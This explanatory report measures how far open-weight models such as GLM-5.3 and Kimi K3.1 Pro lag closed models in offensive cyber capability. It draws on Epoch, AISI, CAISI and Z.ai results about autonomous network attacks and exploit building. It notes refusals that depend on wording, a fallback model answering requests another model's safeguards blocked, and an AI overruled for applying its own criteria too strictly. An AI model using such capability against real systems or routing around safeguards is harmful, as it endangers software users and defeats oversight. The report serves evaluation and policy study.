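If open-weight models are further behind in cyber, the April releases are the most obvious cause. Epoch AI estimated in June that GPT-5.5 alone was about three months ahead of the trend. If closed models had stayed on trend, they would have reached 162 only in late July and 160 a month or two earlier, and GLM-5.3 would have been four or five months behind in mid-October. The April releases would then account for most of the difference between the cyber lag and the general lag. This calculation is rough, because the June estimate had a wide interval and Epoch has since changed the index.

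GPT-5.5 passed GLM-5.3's score just 16 days after Mythos Preview did, so Mythos Preview by itself adds only about half a month to the lag measured at a score of 160. It will add more to the lag for open-weight models that score between 162 and 165, because no other closed model is known to have reached that range in April.

The index's emphasis on exploit tests is another possible cause. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considers its GLM-5.3 model better at reviewing code and at discovering and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. How much the emphasis on exploits lowers the model's score is unknown, but measuring the lag separately for each skill would show it.

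A third explanation is that rivals had less chance to copy. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others work out how it was done. Part of this is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, so other developers had few of its answers to train on. Developers of closed models also block many hacking requests, which would keep the most useful examples out of reach.

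This is conjecture, and one fact counts against it. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score without changing the base model. KrASIA reports that the company attributes its cyber gains to expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Cyber tasks suit this training well because a program can check whether an attack worked. A developer that trains its model this way has less need for a rival's answers.

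The longer lag may also have little to do with cyber. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Scores on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. A lag of this length could appear in any single subject where closed models have recently improved fast, while an average over many subjects would smooth it out.

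### Measuring cyber skill in hours

Lyptus Research, which supplied two of the simpler tests on Epoch's June list, has estimated the cyber lag differently, using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

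The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study covers 291 tasks. Time horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. They doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind.

The lag is thus one doubling of task length, so when the best closed models could handle three-hour tasks, the best open-weight models could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. This result is close to Epoch's, although Lyptus measured the lag before its data included Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3. AISI has estimated a similar lag of four to seven months from its own cyber tests.

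The three estimates agree closely, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Epoch's index includes AISI's results and some of Lyptus's, and all three groups test many of the same models.

The Lyptus study also shows how much a model's horizon depends on its token budget. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. That is a 3.4-fold increase, or about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent pace of progress. This is longer than the lag between open-weight and closed models.

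If testers give every model the same token budget, much of this effect cancels out, unless some models make better use of extra tokens than others. The effect can badly distort comparisons between scores that different companies measured with different budgets. Attackers also aren't bound by the tester's limit. Someone who pays for ten million tokens with an older model may get further than someone who stops a newer one at two million.

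### Counting how long each score stood unmatched

A larger comparison from 2026 covers general capability, using 17 benchmarks rather than a single index. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually at every five percentage points. They then measure the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each.

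The analysts kept about 110 such measurements. They discarded cases where a benchmark lacked a major model that would probably have changed the result. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made these decisions at first, and the analysts overruled it where they found it too strict.

Open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on eight that are at least partly private. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so this pattern is probably real, although the exact numbers each depend on only a few dozen measurements.

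This method records a lag only when an open-weight model matches a closed model's score, so closed models' newest, unmatched scores don't count. That keeps the latest figure comparable with earlier ones, but a slowdown among open-weight developers would show up late. The Cyber ECI works the same way. In October, GLM-5.3's lag depended on when closed models had passed 160, and nobody yet knew how long an open-weight model would take to reach 171.

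By Raschka's dates, the lag of individual models has not steadily grown or shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, which matches the 4.3 months above. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon Ergo 175. A trend line through only the Chinese models of 2026 would suggest that the lag is shrinking quickly, but adding Ergo, the newest model, would reverse the trend.

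Cloutier and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to draw one line through several years of benchmark scores. They say each benchmark belongs to an era, because its makers designed it to separate the models of that time and lost interest once developers had saturated it. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and choose separate tests for each. For the first era, they compare Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests covering school maths, short programs, trivia and general knowledge.

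They ran most of the tests themselves, setting up the open-weight models as users would have at release. They found that open-weight developers have caught up with the closed model that began each era in half the time they took in the era before.

This and the finding that the lag has grown since January 2025 can both be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time needed to match the first closed model of an era. By the time an open-weight model matches that model, closed developers may have released several better ones. Open-weight developers can match each breakthrough faster than the last while falling further behind the current frontier, provided closed developers are speeding up as well.

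Their criticism applies only partly to the Cyber ECI. The index puts capture-the-flag exercises from 2024 on the same scale as browser attacks from 2026, but the older tests are nearly saturated and have little influence on whether a model scores 160 or 165. A harder problem is that the mix of skills that make up "cyber" changes. If building exploits becomes the skill that separates models, as it did in spring 2026, a single scale can't distinguish a model that is six months behind at everything from one that is two months behind at finding flaws and a year behind at exploiting them.

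### Why the estimates differ

Most estimates of the lag in cyber and general capability fall between two and seven months. The exception is the private benchmarks, which show a lag of eight to ten months, and there are two main explanations for the difference.

One possibility, raised above, is that open-weight developers train more aggressively for public benchmarks. If so, private tests would measure the lag more accurately. GLM-5.3's best-known cyber results come from CyberGym and ExploitBench, both public, and Z.ai ran those tests itself. Practising on cyber tasks also improves real skill, but a high score after such training probably still overstates the model's ability somewhat.

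The other explanation is how testers run private benchmarks. To keep the questions secret, they often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model. Faults in such copies can lower the scores slightly and are hard to detect. Some closed developers have also seen "private" questions. OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics test FrontierMath, and every company that serves a model through its own API can see the questions that testers send. Both effects make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. The true lag in general capability may therefore lie between the two sets of figures, though faulty copies seem unlikely to explain a four-month difference.

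Measurement error also gives an advantage to whichever side has more models in the test. Suppose three closed models come out in the same month, each with a true score of 158, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of two points. The probability that at least one scores 160 or more is about 40%, although none is that good. If one does, the date on which closed models "reached" 160 will be too early and the measured lag too long. Testers usually cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so on the whole this inflates the measured lag.

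The same luck can instead make the lag look too short when a study, like Epoch's, starts from the single best open-weight model. GLM-5.3 may lead the others partly because the errors in its scores happened to be favourable. Averaging over several open-weight models, as Epoch did on the general index, reduces this problem.

Release dates don't account for the time developers have a model before releasing it. Anthropic had the unfinished version of Mythos Preview before 7 April. Epoch AI found that version very close to GPT-5.5, and it was probably slightly above GLM-5.3's level.

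Newer closed and open-weight models have come out since October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index in November, five points above October's best closed models. Moonshot has released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on its newest cyber ranges.

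## What the British and American government institutes measured

Many of the scores behind the benchmark estimates come from developers, who choose their own settings. AISI and CAISI run the tests themselves. They give every model the same tools and limits and test closed models with the developer's filters and monitoring switched off, because filters would make a model look less capable than it is. Between July and December 2026, the two institutes published results for five open-weight models.

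### AISI's estimate of July 2026

AISI's first public estimate of the cyber lag was four to seven months. The institute tested the two open-weight models it considered most likely to be the leaders, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part of the test used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites, and finding and exploiting flaws. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that allow a comparison with older models. Of these, 18 are at the easiest of AISI's four difficulty levels, 25 at the second, 19 at the third and eight at the expert level. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

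GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though the evidence is weak at the hardest level, where a single task is worth 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A limit of 2.5 million tokens is low, and Lyptus Research had shown how much further a model can get with more. But when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

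The second part used cyber ranges, chiefly "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the leading cyber model even then. Closed models had therefore passed DeepSeek's level by the time Sonnet 4.5 was released, if not before, so DeepSeek lagged by more than seven months on this range. The estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek's lag.

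AISI had earlier measured longer lags, of six to ten months, in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The cyber lag thus seems to have shrunk while the lag on the 17 general benchmarks described above grew. AISI did not claim that the trend would continue. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, and nobody yet knew whether an open-weight model could repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

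AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, such as adapting its harness to them. It thinks its results slightly understate what the models can do, in which case the true lag is a little shorter.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated these costs:

| | Range run of 100 million tokens | Narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
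|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 85 dollars | 15.17 dollars |
| GLM-5.2 | about 46 dollars | 6.12 dollars |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 85 dollars | 12.50 dollars |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.19 dollars | 0.28 dollars |

One range run with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help on tasks where the model succeeds occasionally, but much less if it gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so real prices may differ.

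### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber, but that GLM-5.2's overall capability was at the level of the older GPT-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. A faulty copy of an open-weight model can score too low, so CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its copy worked.

CAISI used two current cyber tests: ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult capture-the-flag exercises that CAISI put together from a university training site.

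| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hardest set) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview leads on the first test and GPT-5.5 leads on the second, so even the ranking of the closed models depends on the skill tested. GLM-5.2 is last on both tests.

To get from such scores to a single number, CAISI uses a simpler relative of Epoch's formula. It gives the probability that a model solves one particular task as

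probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. The formula has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at telling models apart. CAISI reports the result on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. For cyber, the calculation also includes scores from two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

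In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack without stating its purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on a request's wording than on what the model would have to build.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests, because the way the model was hosted prevented them from running the full set.

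| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the model's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the average of 76%. The institutes did not name the closed models, but at least one must have been considerably stronger than Mythos Preview, which CAISI had measured at 57.2% two weeks earlier.

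The gap between zero and 20 is very large in points, but it doesn't imply an equally long lag in time. Lee and Brumley had found that GPT-5.5 could use only one of the 41 flaws to run its own code, and GPT-5.5 came out three months before Kimi K3's weights. Very few closed models could do much better in April, and then the best ones improved quickly.

CAISI's ExploitBench scores were 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 32% for Kimi K3. With Mythos Preview, closed models had passed Kimi K3's score by 7 April at the latest. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so the lag on this benchmark was at least 3.6 months, and longer if an earlier closed model also scored 32% or more.

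Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI take this as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten runs.

These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, and a model's score on that test can differ slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment, and neither explains the difference. A gap of two or three points between scores from different reports therefore means little.

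Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber for only a few weeks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and CAISI released its assessment of the model on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Z.ai's own ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, would place it between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's July scores, much nearer to Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai's result for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, but it again suggests that GLM-5.3 is comparable to the closed models of April.

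Japan's AI Safety Institute has also tested GLM-5.3. Its results, published on 30 October, show that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai's own figures show an improvement of about the same size.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-protected networks

In July, AISI had left open whether open-weight models could repeat the April jumps. On 8 December 2026, it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones.

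*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same harness and the same standard security tools, without internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine; the model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 of 23 |
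| Doing Life Advanced | Similar, but with patched machines and restricted accounts; the model starts outside, with no password | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No deliberately planted way in, and none known after a security review | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

Ten runs are too few to rank two models this close. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and two out of ten with a rate between about 3% and 56%. The average number of steps is more informative because every run contributes to it, and the models' averages were one step apart. "Comparable" is a fair description, but one model could be much more reliable than the other.

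The failures on Zero Energy also don't rule out occasional success. A model that could complete the range one time in five would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. There is still a clear gap with the best closed models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

Faisal puts the cost of a successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run at about 42 dollars. If failed runs cost about the same, each success would cost roughly 140 dollars on Doing Life and 420 dollars on the advanced version, counting the failures. Both figures are still very low compared with a human expert's wages.

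Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so the testers had no safeguards to get around.

The new ranges are more realistic than "The Last Ones", but they still lack many of a real company's defenses. Nobody monitors the network or responds to the attack, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI planted the attack path in both Doing Life ranges, and none of the three networks uses cloud services.

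AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same since July, while openly available models had become more skilled. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released on 4 November, 4.9 months after Mythos 5.

The true lag could be longer, because Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model at this level. Mythos Preview was two months older and only modestly weaker on other cyber tests. If it would have matched Mythos 5 on these ranges, the lag to the release of the weights was 6.9 months. Both this figure and the lag measured from Mythos 5 fall within AISI's July estimate.

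### Why GLM-5.2 was further behind on the range

By exact release dates, GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on narrow tasks and 6.7 months behind on "The Last Ones". The length of the attack seems the obvious reason for the larger gap, since small weaknesses add up over many steps. A model with a 98% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps will complete the whole attack 52% of the time, compared with 38% for a model with a 97% chance at each step.

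But this can't lengthen a lag in months by itself, because the lag depends only on which closed model did equally well. If GLM-5.2 had been as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, the two would have done equally well on the range too, however long it was. Unless the difference was due to chance, GLM-5.2 must have had some weakness that the narrow tasks did not reveal.

The weakness may have been too small for the narrow tasks to detect. Seventy tasks cannot reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 97% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time, but a 32-step attack magnifies the difference.

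GLM-5.2 may also have stopped at step 11 because it lacked a single skill, which would fit with it keeping pace with Opus 4.6 until then. A model that lacks one skill loses a few points in an average over 70 tasks. On a range, it cannot get past the first step that requires that skill, so it scores nothing for later steps it might have managed. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

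Or GLM-5.2 may have been worse at keeping track of a long operation. Narrow tasks barely test this, since a model can finish them before it loses track.

Chance could account for some of the difference too. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, although the others gave broadly similar results. The closed frontier also moves in steps, so with a slightly better performance on the range, GLM-5.2 could have matched Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5, removing the entire 2.4-month difference.

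GLM-5.2 stopped at step 11, but a month later Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, so whatever stopped GLM-5.2 didn't hold back open-weight models for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the new ranges is longer than GLM-5.2's lag on narrow tasks, by 0.6 months counting from Mythos 5 or 2.6 months counting from Mythos Preview. Open-weight models may therefore still be weaker at long attacks, but the clearest evidence for this comes from the models of the first half of 2026.

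### What independent and private tests add

An index can only use published scores. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it noted that Z.ai had reported no cyber results for the model, so the first scores had to come from outside testers. The institutes also report poor results, such as Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41.

Private tests also guard against training for the test. For example, Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another language.

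| Programming test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 points |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 points |

Training for the public test is probably not the whole explanation. The best models score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room for differences between them, and the two tests require different skills. But the public scores alone made GLM-5.2 look much closer to GPT-5.5 than it was.

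CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 is not protected against training for the test, because ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, Cybench and CVE-Bench are all public. AISI's cyber ranges are the best check against this. They are AISI's own, and the three it used in December were new, so Moonshot had little chance to prepare for them. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5, which is good evidence that the most recent gains of open-weight models are real.

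### How far the institutes confirm Epoch's result

Most of the institutes' lags are the time between two model releases, while Epoch's six to seven months are very probably counted back from October 2026. To compare them fairly, we need to measure every lag up to the date the open-weight model became available to download.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag when the weights came out |
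|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| CAISI's combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Epoch's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.7 months |
| AISI's new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.9 months |

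Five of the six lags are within a month of each other. Epoch's headline figure looks longer than most of the institutes' results mainly because Epoch counted to a later date. Epoch and CAISI also agree on the top open-weight model. Barry names GLM-5.3 as the best in October, as CAISI did in September.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because Epoch's index includes AISI's narrow tasks and ranges. CAISI's measurement is more independent. It uses three of the same tests as Epoch (ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench), but CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench. This guards against mistakes in other people's measurements, but a fault in the test itself would still affect both results.

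AISI's December result is the most independent check on Epoch's estimate. AISI published it almost eight weeks after the estimate and tested a different company's model on ranges that Epoch could not have used. The result supports a lag of roughly five to seven months, but it doesn't confirm GLM-5.3's score.

### Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has overtaken GLM-5.3

At least one open-weight model has probably reached the level of Mythos 5 in attacks on whole networks. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first to do so on its new ranges.

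This is surprising, because Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also reports. The cuts may have been too small to matter much. They may also have affected specialist skills, such as building exploits, more than the general planning and persistence a model needs on a cyber range.

AISI's December tests don't show which explanation is right, because they did not cover exploit development. GLM-5.3 probably still leads in that area. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32% for Kimi K3. To catch up, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had to improve on its predecessor by more than 22 points in an area where Moonshot says it held the model back. Because exploit tests counted heavily in the Cyber ECI, at least in its June version, Kimi K3.1 Pro could score below GLM-5.3 on Epoch's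 index even if it is better at attacking a network.

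## What Z.ai, Anthropic and Irregular reported about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Z.ai's model card, the page that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and every gain comes from post-training. This training raised the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, from 46.2% to 66.9%.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* dates GLM-5.2 to 16 June, when its files appeared on Hugging Face, 59 days before the announcement of GLM-5.3. In that time, Z.ai's best model went from roughly the cyber level of Claude Opus 4.6 to near that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released those two models 61 days apart.

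Z.ai puts the security gains under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" and writes that they came faster than it expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws, so "emergent" does not mean that the model had no security training. news.baeke.info (2026) adds that Z.ai had expected its new training data to improve flaw detection. Z.ai was probably surprised by how far the skill carried over to exploitation, where GLM-5.3 improved most on its predecessor.

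Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this two-week delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploits.

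Secondary sources disagree about GLM-5.3's size. Hugging Face counts 753 billion parameters in the published files, while SemiAnalysis puts GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in a "744B class". The difference is about 1% and probably depends on whether auxiliary parts of the model are counted. GLM-5.3 Flash is a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion at a time, according to the cloud provider Vultr. At one byte per parameter, the full GLM-5.3 would fill about 750 gigabytes, so the minimum of 217 gigabytes that KIberblick gave must refer to a heavily compressed copy or to Flash.

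### The scores Z.ai published

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with several other models on three of the tests Epoch uses. The ExploitGym rows give the number of successful attacks within each time limit.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
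| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

It is not entirely clear which Anthropic model the Mythos 5 column describes. In their Reuters report on the launch, Baptista and Chen attribute the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's model card lists the same scores under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fallback probably means another model answered the requests Fable 5's safeguards blocked. If so, the column may understate what Mythos 5 can do. The ExploitBench figures look about right, though, since UK AISI and CAISI had measured an average of 76% for leading US closed models in July.

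Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the highest reasoning setting and no web tools. On CyberGym, the model had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks and no time limit. Z.ai deleted the projects' version histories, which could have revealed how the developers fixed each flaw, and blocked all websites except a few needed to install basic tools.

GLM-5.3 leads on this test by about ten tasks, or 0.7 percentage points. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the result is a tie.

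On ExploitBench, Z.ai kept to the official limit of 300 turns. It ran each of the 41 tasks in three revisions and credited GLM-5.3 with every capability it reached in at least one of them. This gives a higher score than averaging single attempts would. A model that reaches a capability half the time has a seven in eight chance of reaching it at least once in three independent tries. The rule does not favour GLM-5.3 if the other models were scored the same way, as the official settings require.

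Z.ai applied ExploitGym's two-hour and six-hour limits to an adjusted time. It converted each model's running time to a standard speed for that model, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, and then added the time spent on tools. This removes the effect of a slow server on a particular day, but a faster model can still do more work. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could write up to 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 up to 288,000.

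Kimi K3 succeeded on 36 tasks in two hours and 70 in six. In six hours it can generate up to 864,000 tokens, about as many as GLM-5.3 could in two. So GLM-5.3 solved nearly three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 in equal time, but only one and a half times as many with roughly equal output. Comparing them at equal output is a fairer measure of skill, though the equal-time comparison matters more for an attacker in a hurry.

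Extra time did little to close the gap with the closed models. Raising the time limit from two hours to six increased GLM-5.3's successes by 24%, compared with 36% for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai describes running ExploitGym itself only on GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, so the closed models' results probably come from their developers, who may have used a different harness.

Z.ai has an interest in good scores. It is a listed company, as KrASIA notes, and it released GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. But it also published two tests on which its model clearly lost. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and repeat all three tests, which no outsider can do with a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

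### A tie on CyberGym and a lag of months

GLM-5.3 could match Anthropic's June model on CyberGym and still be six to seven months behind, as Epoch found, because CyberGym is almost saturated. The best models now have similar scores on it whatever their other abilities. DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro scored 83.3%, so models from four companies are within 1.2 points of one another.

Epoch's formula shows how differently the three tests bear on the index. Suppose each has the slope of 0.15 from the earlier examples, and apply Epoch's caps of 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. The distance between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 on the index scale would then be:

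| Test | Estimated difference in capability |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | GLM-5.3 ahead by about 0.5 points |
| ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 behind by about 7 points |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | GLM-5.3 behind by about 5 points |

The real slopes are different, but GLM-5.3 would be behind overall with any plausible slopes. A tie on one of these tests isn't enough to make the models equal on an index that combines them.

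Benchmark results also suggest that closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level of exploitation by April, at least 4.7 months before its weights came out. In CAISI's test, Mythos Preview had already beaten GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 12% of 869 tasks in two hours. Mythos Preview had solved 17% and GPT-5.5 13% of the full set of 898, before Epoch's correction for impossible tasks. These comparisons are rough because the task sets and harnesses differ.

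The tie also concerns a narrower skill than the launch coverage implied. CyberGym describes a flaw to the model, which only has to trigger it, but Baptista and Chen present CyberGym as testing whether a model can spot flaws in code and check that they are genuine. The software company noze points out, in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, that triggering a described flaw is different from finding one. It is closer to what a security team does after someone has reported a vulnerability.

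### The 2,436 reported vulnerabilities

Separately, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) lists operating systems, browser engines and network protocols among the affected software.

Reports differ on the severity of the findings. SC Media calls 1,097 of them, less than half of the total, medium-to-high, while Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* that Z.ai rated 107 as critical. The 1,097 therefore probably consist of the critical and high-severity flaws.

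Antipov also attributes the discoveries to models of the GLM family, not to GLM-5.3 alone. Earlier models may have found some of the flaws, in which case the total overstates what GLM-5.3 found. He dates the oldest flaw to 1981 and gives the average age as 26.6 years. That average suggests that many of the flaws are in very old code, perhaps from a few large projects, though it may be based on only part of the list.

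Confidence that the 2,436 are real and exploitable depends on who checked them. According to news.baeke.info, Z.ai counted them after an expert review with Chinese security teams, which makes the figure much more reliable than a raw count of crashes. noze recalls that an AI-driven search in the CyberGym research produced 759 crashes, of which manual checking confirmed only nine (about one in 84) as zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers. Many crashes have the same cause, and others are harmless or already known.

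But the experts worked with Z.ai, and their review is weaker confirmation than a fix from the software's maintainers, who know which parts of a program an attacker can reach and which apparent flaws are intended behaviour. Outsiders can check the claim one flaw at a time as the projects publish fixes. Until they have checked a good share of the list, 2,436 is best treated as a count of findings that Z.ai's reviewers accepted.

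### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, in which Fasano and colleagues examined whether the model could build end-to-end exploits (complete working attacks) without human help.

Anthropic had already explained why it pays so much attention to this skill. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that they were most concerned by its ability to turn a vulnerability into partial means of control over a program and then combine these into a full attack. Earlier models had been much weaker at this.

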